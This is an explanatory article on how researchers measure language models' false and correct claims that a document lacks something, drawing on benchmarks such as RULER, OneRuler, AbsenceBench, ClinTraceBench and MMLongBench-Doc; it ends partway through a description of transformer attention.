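# Testing whether language models correctly report what a document does not contain

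## What it means to report that something is absent

Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, summarise reports, review contracts and audit records. This work includes telling readers what a document does not contain. An absence claim is a statement that a document does not contain some named thing, such as "the contract has no termination clause" or "the trial report gives no dropout rate". Researchers test these claims by giving a model a document whose contents they already know and counting how often the model is wrong about what is missing. The results matter to anyone who relies on a model to read for them, because checking an absence claim means reading the document themselves.

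Suppose a bank has a model summarise a 60-page report on a mine, and the model writes that the report never mentions the risk of a dam failure, although page 40 discusses it. This is a false absence (or hallucinated absence), an absence claim about something the document does contain. An analyst who reads only the summary has little reason to suspect the error. If the model had invented a dam inspection, the analyst could have asked for the page and found nothing there, but an absence claim has no corresponding page to check.

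Making up the inspection would have been an invented presence, a statement that a document contains something it does not contain. For any item that somebody can name in advance, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Model reports it absent | Model reports it present |
|---|---|---|
| Item is absent from the document | Correct absence claim | Invented presence |
| Item is in the document | False absence | Correct presence claim |

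Both errors occur in medical reports. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, had language models write reports explaining to clinicians another program's forecast of whether a patient would develop Alzheimer's disease. For some patients, Kamalov hid the results of tests such as brain scans and spinal-fluid assays. Some reports listed a test as unavailable although its result was in the data, which Kamalov also calls a false absence. One report made the opposite error and treated the hidden results as reassuring negative findings.

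The table covers only items that somebody has thought to name, so it leaves out missed omissions, where a reviewer fails to notice that something that should be in a document is not there. For example, a reviewer who reads a contract without a checklist may not notice that it lacks a cap on liability, and may then write nothing about liability. The review contains no false statement about it, so checking the review sentence by sentence will not find the error. To find it, a tester needs a reference to compare against, such as a fuller text or a list. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave models the complete original next to a copy with lines removed. They suspect that models miss the gaps because a gap gives the attention mechanism nothing to attend to. Outside the laboratory, the reference is often just an expectation about what such a document should cover. For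 *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts studied users' questions that a company's privacy policy did not answer. They judged that a reader could reasonably have expected an answer to 95.7% of the relevant, clearly worded ones.

### One passage against every passage

One passage proves that the report mentions dam failure. No single passage can prove that it does not, because the two claims have different logical forms:

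- X is in the document: some passage contains X.
- X is absent from the document: every passage lacks X.

A witness is a passage that refutes an absence claim by itself, because it contains the supposedly missing thing. Page 40 is a witness against the bank's summary, and an analyst who has seen it doesn't need to read anything else to reject the claim. A debater can likewise point to a single passage when the judge has no time to read the whole document. Confirming an absence claim requires a complete search, so even if fifty-nine pages don't mention dams, someone still has to read the sixtieth.

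*Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) describes a program that checks the records of AI agents that work together. Among other things, it decides whether an agent ever met an obligation. If a page of the record shows no sign that the agent did, the checker concludes only that the page contains no such evidence. To conclude that the agent never met the obligation, it needs a recorded deadline and a negative review of every page, and a single positive review blocks that conclusion. Even a complete search covers only the record, and the agent may have acted through a channel that nobody logged.

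Other systems search less thoroughly. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that grades an AI agent's work against a list of criteria, such as whether the agent checked a certain bank account before reporting a total. When the search budget runs out, the program marks every undecided criterion as unmet. An unfinished search therefore gets the same verdict as a complete search that found nothing, although the program's verdicts agreed closely with human ones overall. Retrieval raises the same difficulty in everyday use. *Question-Based Retrieval using Atomic Units for Enterprise RAG* (Raina and Gales, 2024) describes how a typical system answers questions about a company's files: it splits the files into chunks and passes only those that best match the question to the language model. The model may then reply that the files do not mention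 something when it has read only a handful of chunks.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models take account of how much a search covered. One question asks whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and the model sees a list of titles without that phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, or a complete index of the main track only, the answer is unknown. In the paper's notation, S(q) is the scope of the question and S(E) is the scope of the evidence. A "no" requires that the evidence be complete for S(E) and that S(q) ⊆ S(E).

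Researchers built 2,500 pairs of cases with the same question and listed facts, changing only whether the list was complete. Without special instructions, three small models answered "no" in 37%, 41% and 76% of the cases where the right answer was "unknown". They less often made the reverse error of answering "unknown" when a complete list justified a "no", at 22%, 12% and 1%. Stating the rule for when to answer "no" and asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the unjustified "no" answers to between 12% and 28%. But when the only clue that a list was partial was the kind of source it came from, the models recognised this at most 28% of the time under any of four prompts. A model can read every word correctly and still wrongly report that something is absent because it treats part of a document as the whole.

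### Silence, denial and paraphrase

"The report does not mention a dam failure" and "the report rules out a dam failure" are different claims that are easily confused. A text is silent on X if it does not address X, and it denies X if some passage states that X is not so. A text that denies X is therefore not silent on it. If page 40 reads "we found no risk of dam failure", the report does mention the risk. If the report is silent, a summary saying that it rules out the risk contains an invented presence, because the text contains no such denial.

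Fact-checking prompts sometimes have to state that missing evidence does not refute a claim. The prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, allows the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient". It reserves "refuted" for evidence that contains a statement incompatible with the claim. Without that rule, *LLMpedia* warns, a naive judge model treats silence as refutation and inflates the count of false claims. Human-made data do not always keep this distinction either. For *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators reviewed questions already labeled "yes" or "no" in an existing dataset and marked 13% of them unanswerable. One question was whether US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the accompanying passage did not mention Australia.

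Some documents let a reader conclude that what they leave out does not exist. If a complete railway timetable lists no train at 3 a.m., there is no such train. This follows from what logicians call the closed-world assumption, that anything the record does not state is false. Under the open-world assumption, it remains unknown. *When Verification Fails* (2026) adapts both assumptions into rules for judging a scientific claim. The closed-world rule accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it, while the open-world rule accepts it unless the evidence contradicts it. If a report on a mine does not mention the dam, that is no evidence that the dam is safe unless the report was meant to list every risk.

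A document can also discuss an idea without using the expected word. In 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, compared AI summaries of public submissions with summaries by people. One task was to find references to ASIC. An assessor whose comments interest.co.nz reprinted complained that the AI had missed much of the commentary on ASIC, including a passage on page 4 under the heading "corporate regulator". A text search for "ASIC" might have missed it too. Elsewhere, the human summary stated that there were no references to ASIC, while the AI added analysis that was not in the document. Models have improved a great deal since then, but it is still hard for testers to establish that an idea is absent. A text search settles whether a phrase occurs, but two careful graders may disagree about how loose a paraphrase counts as expressing an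 idea. Min and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests on real documents by asking about exact phrases, whose absence they could confirm by string matching.

### How many absence claims are true

Someone who has just read an absence claim wants to know how likely it is to be true. That depends on three quantities. Let a be the share of checked items that are truly absent from the document, and t the share of those absent items that the model reports as absent. Let f be the false-absence rate: of the items that are in the document, the share that the model reports as absent. Then

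share of absence claims that are true = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

In a checklist of 1,000 items with a = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, 100 items are absent from the document, and the model correctly reports 90 of them as absent. It also reports 45 of the 900 present items as absent. A third of its 135 absence claims are therefore false, even though it errs on only 5% of the items in the document.

Doctors call this quantity the positive predictive value, the probability that a patient with a positive test result has the disease. It falls as the disease gets rarer, even if the test stays the same. For that reason, *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* cautions against reading it directly off a study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. The same caution applies to benchmarks, because with the same t and f, 95% of the model's absence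 claims would be true on a test set where half the items are absent, and 27% would be true on documents where 2% are absent.

When few items are absent, lowering f can raise the share of true claims more than raising t can. In the worked example, catching every absent item (t = 1) would raise that share only from 67% to 69%. Halving f would raise it to 80%, and reaching 95% would require lowering f to about 0.5%.

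t and f tend to rise together. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) reports both for an 8-billion-parameter model that answered questions about long documents with tables and figures. Without special instructions, the model declined 45.5% of the unanswerable questions and 6.2% of the answerable ones. When told to reply "Not answerable" if the evidence did not contain the answer, it declined 74.6% of the unanswerable questions but also 27.7% of the answerable ones, even though it had the pages that held the answers. Declining to answer is not quite the same as claiming absence, and the test did not fix a at 0.1. With that value in the formula, though, the instruction cuts the share of refusals that are justified from 45% to 23%, and asking the model to reason first raises it only to 32%. Multiple-choice tests show a similar trade-off. In *Your Benchmark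 Is Not Saturated* (2026), a printed "none" option made all eleven models less likely to answer questions that had no correct option, but made ten of them more likely to reject questions that had one.

A model's f also depends on its input and prompt. Across 38,400 reports from three small open models, Kamalov found a false absence in 3.0% of the reports for which every test result was available, and in 0.19% of those for which at least one was missing. The prompt that told the model to state which tests were missing had the highest rate of any prompt, at 1.0%. Templates with a field that the model could fill with "none" produced no false absences.

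### Unanswerable questions

Tests of this kind grew out of research on reading comprehension. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) of 2016 paired questions with Wikipedia paragraphs that always contained the answer, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that seemed to fit best. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these questions to look answerable and made sure each paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A careless reader asked for the treaty's name gives the name of the Act. A system got full marks on such a question only if it abstained, meaning that it declined to answer because the text does not settle the question.

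The best of the three systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested reached an F1 score of 66.3. F1 measures word overlap with the accepted answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Humans reached 89.5, and a system that always abstained would have scored 48.9. The researchers also inspected 100 of the questions labeled unanswerable and found that 7 had an answer in the paragraph, so a system lost marks for answering those 7 correctly.

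Later work put similar questions to language models. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that results on AbstentionBench, a benchmark of twenty datasets, showed that training a model to reason can make it worse at abstaining, and that other researchers blame grading schemes that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. SQuAD 2.0 did reward abstention, but its setting was easier than the bank's. About half of its test questions are unanswerable, so a claim of absence would be right about half the time even by chance. Its source paragraphs are also short enough for a person to search completely in less than a minute. Raina and Gales counted an average of 123 words in the original SQuAD's validation set, whereas a 60-page report might run to 20,000 words.

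## Long-document tests that allow the answer "not in the text"

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English takes about 1.33 tokens per word, so the bank's 60-page report would come to roughly 27,000 tokens. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of *The Great Gatsby* as about 64,000 tokens and lists models that accept between 200,000 and a little over a million tokens at once. A model that accepts a long text may still overlook parts of it. Researchers test for this by hiding facts in long texts and asking about them, but in the most widely used tests the text always contains the fact.

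### Tests in which the answer is always there

The best-known test is needle-in-a-haystack, which Gregory Kamradt released in 2023. The tester inserts one unrelated sentence (the needle) at a chosen depth in a long text, such as a series of essays by the investor Paul Graham, and asks a question that only this sentence answers. The tester repeats this at other depths and text lengths. Kamradt's needle was about San Francisco. In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a needle that is easier to vary, "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", and at the end of the text asked for the number.

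RULER has thirteen tasks, eight of them needle tests. In some needle tests, the text contains several needles about different words, and the model must give the number for only one word. In others, it must give every number listed for one word, or the numbers for several words. Another task scatters statements such as "X1 = 12345" and "X2 = X1" through the text, and the model must find every variable equal to 12345. In two tasks, the model must find the most common words in a long list. In the remaining two, it must answer a question using a paragraph hidden among unrelated ones.

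Hsieh and colleagues ran 17 models on 500 examples of each task at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Nearly all the models found a single needle almost every time, but their scores on the full set of tasks fell as the texts grew longer. The passing standard was the score of an older, small model at 4,000 tokens. Developers advertised all 17 models for at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half met the standard at that length.

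Every item in the thirteen tasks has an answer. SQuAD 2.0 could have supplied unanswerable questions for the paragraph tasks, but Hsieh and colleagues inserted paragraphs that contain the answer. They also wrote the opening words of each reply, partly to stop models from refusing to answer. A reply passed if it contained the required output, so on a task that asked for a number, a list of every number in the text would also have passed.

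A perfect score on a test whose answers are always in the text doesn't show whether a model can correctly report that something is absent. Suppose a program finds the sentence that best matches the question and copies the number in it. If a text contains four needles, each giving a number for a different word, the program answers correctly about any of those words. When the question is about a fifth word, it still copies one of the four numbers. This program would pass RULER's single-answer needle tasks with t = 0, because it never reports an absent item as absent. The test doesn't measure the false-absence rate f either. A model that finds every needle when the question presupposes one might report some of the same needles missing when the question allows that answer.

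Researchers still use these tests on recent models. In 2026 Belcak and colleagues ran needle tests of up to about 500,000 tokens, and all thirteen RULER tasks, on GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5. They either gave the model the whole text or had it search the text with commands and open short excerpts, under instructions to read only what it needed. Across seven long-text benchmarks, scores with searching ranged from 0.4 percentage points lower to 40 points higher than scores with the whole text.

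Searching is a sound way to find a needle, because one matching passage is enough to show that it is there. Searching is riskier when the model has to conclude that something is absent, because a model that opens only matching excerpts can miss a paraphrase. Belcak and colleagues gave their models a tool for finding synonyms, which should help, but a test that always contains the needle cannot measure how much the tool improves claims of absence.

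### Adding "none" to the question

*One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) introduces OneRuler, a version of RULER in which the needle may be missing. It covers 26 languages, including English, Chinese, Sesotho and Tamil, at lengths of 8,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Native speakers translated the instructions. The surrounding text in each language is a book, such as *Little Women* in English or *War and Peace* in Russian. Each task has 50 prompts for each language and length, for a total of 5,200 per model.

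The prompt includes a question about which "special magic numbers" the text gives for a certain word, followed by the instruction "If no such numbers exist, please answer 'none'." This instruction appears in all five needle variants, although the needle is missing in only one.

| Variant | Needles in the text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One, about the word in the question | Its number |
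| Multi-key | Four, about four different words | The number for the one word in the question |
| Multi-value | Four, all about the word in the question | All four numbers |
| Multi-query | Several, about different words | The numbers for both words in the question |
| None | Four, all about other words | "none" |

Kim and colleagues ran the single-needle task with and without the added sentence. Averaged over the models, the sentence lowered accuracy by 32% at 128,000 tokens, and it caused errors far more often in long texts than in short ones. The needle was in the text in both conditions, so every "none" was a false absence. Weak reading does not fully explain these errors, since the models found many of the same needles when the prompt did not suggest that they might be missing. A printed "none" option had a similar effect in the multiple-choice tests of *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*.

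Several of the models answered "none" when the number was in the text. The OpenAI model o3-mini-high, which reasons at length before it answers, was much more likely to do this than the others, and it got more single-needle questions wrong. Across all the needle variants at 128,000 tokens, it scored 67% in English and 92% in Polish. It wrote far more reasoning on the questions it got wrong than on those it got right.

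Another model, DeepSeek-R1, missed a number despite an apparently careful search. The question asked for every magic number for the word "field" in *Little Women*, and the task plants four. In its written reasoning, the model went through the first twelve chapters one at a time and recorded nine of them as having no such number. It reported three numbers in total, and may have missed the fourth in a chapter it had recorded as empty.

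Kim and colleagues offer two guesses about the cause. The added sentence may make models too cautious, or developers may have trained them on needle tests with no "none" option. Unfamiliarity with the format could explain a drop in accuracy, but it doesn't clearly explain why a model trained to always return a number would choose "none".

In some texts, models given this prompt said the answer was missing when it was there. When all four needles were distractors, models given the same prompt often made the opposite error and returned one of the distractors' numbers.

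Accuracy also varied widely by language. On the single-needle task, the gap between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest grew from 11% at 8,000 tokens to 34% at 128,000. At the two longest lengths, average accuracy over all needle variants was 88% in Polish, 83.9% in English and 62.1% in Chinese. These figures include errors of every kind, but they suggest that an error rate measured in English may not hold in another language.

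The 32% drop was measured on models from early 2025 or before, so it is not an estimate for current models. For a given model, though, real documents may be harder than OneRuler. A sentence about magic numbers stands out in a novel and repeats the word in the question, while a contract clause sits among similar clauses and may use different words from the question. Models that review contracts sometimes wrongly answer that there is no related clause.

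### Answering questions about things that are not there

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured invented presences in 35 open-weight models. Roig, who works at the AI vendor Kamiwaza, used fixed templates to turn a database of made-up facts into documents. The database determines what the documents contain, so nobody has to search them to establish that something is absent. Some questions were about entities that appear nowhere in the documents, and others were about an optional detail that a particular document leaves out. Roig's fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong, typically by supplying an answer, and it corresponds to 1 − t.

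The table gives results for five of the models, each at the best of four randomness settings. The second column shows how often each model correctly answered questions whose answer was in a single document.

| Model | Facts found, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication, 32,000 | Fabrication, 128,000 | Fabrication, 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% | 12.4% | not tested |
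| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

At 32,000 tokens, about the length of the bank's report, the median model invented an answer to roughly a quarter of these questions. Most models fabricated more often as the text got longer, and all eleven that Roig tested at 200,000 tokens did so at least 10% of the time. A model's size was a poor predictor of how often it fabricated. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the 8-billion-parameter model fabricated 40% of the time, the 70-billion model 50%, and the 405-billion model 27%.

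Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air found facts about equally well, but their fabrication rates differed by 46 percentage points. A test like RULER would miss this difference because it measures only how well a model finds information that is in the text. Roig's study tested models available around the end of 2025 on English documents, and included none of the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

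Models also invented more answers when given more text in a test on medical histories. For *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) had a language model rewrite the records of 385 patients as conversations between patient and doctor. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records without names. For 1,500 questions about laboratory results or medication, the history does not state the answer, so the correct reply is "insufficient information". Another 1,500 questions ask for a laboratory value that the history states.

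Wang and colleagues gave each model the conversation from the last visit, the full history, or a condensed table of all visits. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of laboratory values the model reported correctly, and the second is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained.

| Model | Last visit only | Full history | Table of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% / 88% | 81% / 70% | 89% / 56% |
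| GPT-4o-mini | 15% / 90% | 78% / 70% | 89% / 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% / 99% | 81% / 91% | 92% / 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% / 93% | 84% / 75% | 92% / 44% |

All four models abstained less often with the full history than with the last visit alone. Part of this gap arose because the automatic grader missed some wordy refusals. A more lenient grader reduced the average gap from 16 percentage points to 9. When the models wrongly answered a question with the full history, about 54% of the errors were made-up values, so confusion between visits was not the main cause.

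When models received only the last visit, they missed more than four in five laboratory values, because most were in conversations that they had not received. This is a reason not to show a model less of the record. If such a model replies that there is insufficient information, that may be true of the last visit but false of the patient's whole history, and a reader who does not know how much the model saw will probably assume that it refers to the whole history.

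A study of smaller models gives weaker support for the same pattern. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,000 questions about long patient histories. Of these questions, 286 rested on a premise that the history did not support. On average, the models handled these correctly 14.8% of the time when given the full history, 30.7% when given only the most recent visits, and 28.7% to 33.5% when given passages or facts selected by a search.

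Mistral's results distort the comparison because, with the full history, it gave no valid answer to most questions, and these failures counted as errors. Of the other three models, Llama and GLM-4 did better with recent visits than with the full history, but Qwen did worse (8.7% with recent visits, 16.8% with the full history).

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from twenty datasets. These include SQuAD 2.0, but many of the questions concern false premises, matters of opinion or recent events rather than gaps in a document. Larger models abstained hardly better than smaller ones, and extra training in reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average. In OneRuler, by contrast, a reasoning model answered "none" too readily. The difference may come from the prompts, since Kim and colleagues suggested "none"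 in every one, whereas AbstentionBench mostly doesn't tell the model that a question may have no answer.

### Scoring both errors

A program that answered "not in the text" to every question would have a fabrication rate of zero in Roig's study, a perfect score on OneRuler's "none" variant, and correct answers to all 1,500 unanswerable questions in ClinTraceBench. For that reason, Wang and colleagues use scores on those ClinTraceBench questions only to rank systems. The program's false-absence rate would be 100%, so it would be useless to anyone who wants to know what a document contains.

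A program that never answers "none" has f = 0 and t = 0. OneRuler's five needle variants are equally common, so a program that always answers "none" would score 20% on them. One that found every needle but never answered "none" would score 80%, despite failing every question whose needle is absent. Averaging t and 1 − f instead gives both programs 50%, whatever the mix of questions.

ClinTraceBench has equal numbers of laboratory and unanswerable questions, so scores on the two can be averaged in a similar way. A system that always abstained would average 50%. The four models do barely better when given only the last visit, averaging between 52% and 56%. They average between 68% and 78% with the table of visits, and between 74% and 86% with the full history. Scores are highest with the last visit on unanswerable questions and with the table on laboratory questions, but the full history gives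 the highest average for three of the four models.

Some earlier benchmarks guarded against excessive abstention. In *Attribute or Abstain*, Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024) scored whether the passages a model cited supported its answers to questions about long documents. They left abstentions out of that score because they need no citation, but recognised that this could reward a model for abstaining too often. They therefore added Unanswerable F1, which measures whether a model abstains on the right questions.

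They also used this score to compare reading a whole document with reading only retrieved parts of it. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-4 scored 71 when it read the whole paper and cited passages from it, and 56 when it saw only two retrieved paragraphs. Three of the other four models also lost at least 11 points. But on Wikipedia articles, GPT-4 scored slightly higher with the retrieved paragraphs, so the effect of retrieval depends on the document and on how well the search works.

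An F1 score also depends on a, the share of questions that are unanswerable. If the score combines recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which a system abstains) with precision (the share of its abstentions that are justified), a system that always abstains scores 2a / (1 + a). That is 67% when half the questions are unanswerable and 18% when a tenth are.

Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that are justified, but they found it generally high and focused on recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Precision would be lower on documents where few items are absent, as would the share of absence claims that are true.

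Roig's figures put an upper limit on f, which the study does not report. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 answered 97.7% of the single-document questions correctly. The remaining answers could be wrong values or false claims of absence, so f is at most 2.3%. If a tenth of the items on a checklist are absent, at least 83% of the model's absence claims would be true. For Llama 3.1 70B, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 36%. The true shares could be much higher, but calculating them would require a count of the replies that wrongly said the information was missing.

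### When "none" is a correct answer

The answer key used to count these errors can itself be inconsistent about absence. The 2024 benchmark MMLongBench-Doc has 1,082 questions about 135 PDF files averaging 47.5 pages, and about a fifth of the questions are deliberately unanswerable. Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, found that the original key had two different answers for missing things. Of the 287 questions that begin with "how many", 14 had the answer 0, for example because there were no cats or airplanes to count. Another 56 had the answer "Not answerable", though many of them had essentially the same form as those 14.

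For one brochure, the answer key gave zero dogs and zero cats on page 17 and two people with scarves on page 5, but "Not answerable" for people with sunglasses on the same page. However well it reads the document, a model that replies "0" whenever it finds none of the thing in question loses marks on questions like the one about sunglasses, and a model that declines to answer in such cases loses marks on questions like those about dogs and cats.

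Zhang's rule is that "none" (or "0") is a correct reading when the place named in the question exists and the thing is verifiably absent from it. A street photograph that shows three cars, a box truck and no bicycle supports the answer that it contains no bicycles. Zhang reviewed all 208 questions with the answer "Not answerable" in the revised set and changed the key for 14 of them, so that it accepts "none" or "0" as well. In four kinds of case the key should stay as it is:

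- The place does not exist. The question may concern page 400 of a shorter document, or a "Figure 10" in a paper that has no such figure.
- The document never mentions the thing at all. Examples are Beijing in a survey of media in Nepal, and a microwave in a dishwasher manual.
- The question asks what is missing from an unlimited set, such as which signal icons cannot be found in a phone's status bar.
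- There are some of the things, but fewer than the question supposes. One question asks for "another two companies" when the slides give a phone number for only one more.

This rule matches Min and colleagues' condition for answering "no". A reader can inspect all of a photograph and find no bicycle, because the photograph is a complete record of what it shows. A survey of Nepal does not cover Beijing, so a count of zero would treat the lack of information as a finding about the city.

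Through two rounds of review, the correct answer to the question about two companies appeared to be "none". Zhang discovered the mistake only when an automatic check, meant to confirm that no such company existed, found one. Zhang therefore recommends running such a check before changing an answer key to accept "none", because a wrongly changed key will keep accepting that incorrect answer and nothing later in the process will reveal the error.

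The original key also gave "Not answerable" for another 14 questions that the document does answer. That is about 6% of the questions originally labeled unanswerable, close to the 7 in 100 that Rajpurkar and colleagues found in SQuAD 2.0. The true share may be higher, because Zhang mainly checked questions that one system had answered confidently and been marked wrong on, and did not fully audit the counting questions. These errors penalize the best models most, because a model that finds the answer appears to have invented it, while a weaker one that misses the passage gets full marks for declining. Roig's method largely avoids this problem because the database fixes the answers before the documents exist.

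Zhang also changed how the benchmark grades replies. A language model now compares each reply with the answer key and is not given the document. A grader that had to read the PDF might fail on a scanned page, miss the passage that supports a correct answer, and wrongly report that the answer was made up.

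## AbsenceBench: finding the lines removed from a copy

The questions in the long-document tests name the thing to look for. AbsenceBench, which Fu and colleagues released in 2025, instead tests whether a model notices what has been left out. The model receives an original document and a copy missing about a tenth of the lines, and must list the missing lines. The correct answer is indisputable because the copy can be checked against the original.

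### The task and its scoring

Fu and colleagues start with a document of n elements, D_orig = {e₁, …, eₙ}. They remove a set D_omit that contains a share p of the elements, with p = 0.1, and leave the rest in order as D_modified. The model sees D_orig and D_modified and has to output D_omit. There are 4,302 items, and the input averages about 5,000 tokens, which is short next to the 128,000 tokens of the longest needle tests in RULER. The items come from three domains:

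- Poetry. These are poems from Project Gutenberg, cut to between 100 and 1,000 lines. The prompt presents the copy as a student's recitation and asks which lines the student missed.
- Numbers. A program generated 1,200 sequences in ascending, descending or random order, with a step of 1, 4, 7 or 13 between numbers. In the ordered sequences, a break in the step reveals the gap even without the original.
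- Pull requests. These are proposed changes to software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each contains 10 to 200 added or deleted lines, and the model must find which of these changes the copy has lost.

A reply gets credit for a missing line only if it reproduces the line exactly. Fu and colleagues could have scored replies by recall, the share of the missing lines that a model lists, but a model that copied out the whole original would then score 100%. They used the micro F1 score instead, which also penalises a model for listing lines that are not missing. Let TP be the number of missing lines that the model lists, FP the number of other lines it lists, and FN the number of missing lines it leaves out. Then

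F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose 10 lines are removed from a copy of a 100-line poem, and a model lists 8 of them along with 4 lines that are still in the copy. Its F1 is 16/22, or 73%. If it listed all 100 lines of the original, its F1 would be 20/110, or 18%.

Micro F1 adds up the counts from all documents before applying the formula, which gives long documents more weight. If the same model found 20 of the 100 lines missing from a 1,000-line poem and listed nothing else, its F1 on that poem would be 33%. The average F1 for the two poems would be 53%, but the micro F1 would be 39%.

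### Scores in 2025

Fu and colleagues tested 14 models from early 2025 or earlier, two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table lists micro F1 scores for some of the 14.

| Model | Average | Poetry | Numbers | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 71.2 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 69.6 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
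| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 30.4 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

The best average score was 71.2, and no model scored above 40.0 on pull requests. Mixtral scored 14.7, although it gets a perfect score on needle tests of the same length. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called the result an example of language models' "jagged frontier", meaning that their strengths and weaknesses are hard to predict.

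Reasoning raised the average score of Gemini and Claude from about 65 to 70, a relative gain of 7.9%, but Claude did slightly worse on poetry with it. Reasoning used about 8,000 extra tokens per item, more than the length of the average input. Fu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models try to rebuild the document as they reason. Gemini's reasoning was on average 5.7 times as long as the original document.

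Scores also depended on poem length and on the prompt. Longer poems were harder even below 5,000 tokens, whereas Fu and colleagues note that length affects needle tests only above about 100,000. For three models, length explained 55% of the variation in F1 on poetry in a linear fit, but 19% on numbers and 8% on pull requests. When the prompt still stated the task at the start but identified the original and the edited copy only after showing both, Claude's poetry score fell from 78.8 to 66.1.

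### Added lines were easier to find

AbsenceBench documents contain many changes, while a needle test may contain only one. To check whether this explained the low scores, Fu and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick copies with lines added at the same rate at which the main test removes them. All three models had F1 scores of about 99.5 on poetry and at least 86.2 on pull requests. Across the two domains, they averaged about 96 on added lines and 39 on removed ones. Fu and colleagues report this difference as a 56.9% drop, but it is 56.9 F1 points.

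The number of changes therefore can't explain the low scores, but the comparison favours added lines for another reason. The additions came from a Harry Potter dataset, and the prompt told the model to expect lines about Harry Potter characters. A model could pick these out of a poem or a piece of code without looking at the original, whereas it has to compare the two versions to find a removed line.

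Otherwise, the tasks are mirror images, because a line missing from the copy is an extra line in the original. A closer control would add lines by the same poet or from the same software project, so that the model would have to compare the two versions in both tasks. If added lines were still much easier to find, the difference would have to come from whether the extra lines are in the original or the copy.

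### Why fewer omissions made the task harder

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of removed lines between 0 and 50%. On poetry and numbers, models generally scored higher when more lines were missing, even though they had more lines to find. The researchers suggest this is because heavier removal leaves longer gaps. Once a model has found the start of a gap, it can repeat lines from the original until it reaches one that is also in the copy.

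If each line has the same chance p of removal, a gap (a run of consecutive missing lines) averages about 1/(1 − p) lines. A 100-line poem that has lost 10% of its lines has about nine gaps for ten missing lines, so the model has to find nearly every missing line separately. If the poem has lost 50%, it has about 25 gaps for 50 missing lines, so each gap the model finds accounts for two missing lines on average.

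Part of the pattern would appear even if a model's error rates never changed, because F1 falls when fewer items are missing, as does the share of absence claims that are true. A model that reports 90% of the missing lines (t = 0.9) and wrongly reports 5% of the lines still in the copy (f = 0.05) has an F1 of 77% when a tenth of the lines are missing and 92% when half are. Separate figures for t and f at each removal rate would show how much of the pattern comes from the length of the gaps.

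Both effects matter outside the test, because a carefully drafted document may lack only one or two important passages, which would put it at the hard end of the range that Fu and colleagues tested.

### The attention explanation

Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from the transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to pass information between tokens. Each token has a query vector q, and each token it can look at has a key vector k and a value vector v. The weight that a token gives to token j is

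w_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. The token then receives the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σ_j w_j v_j.

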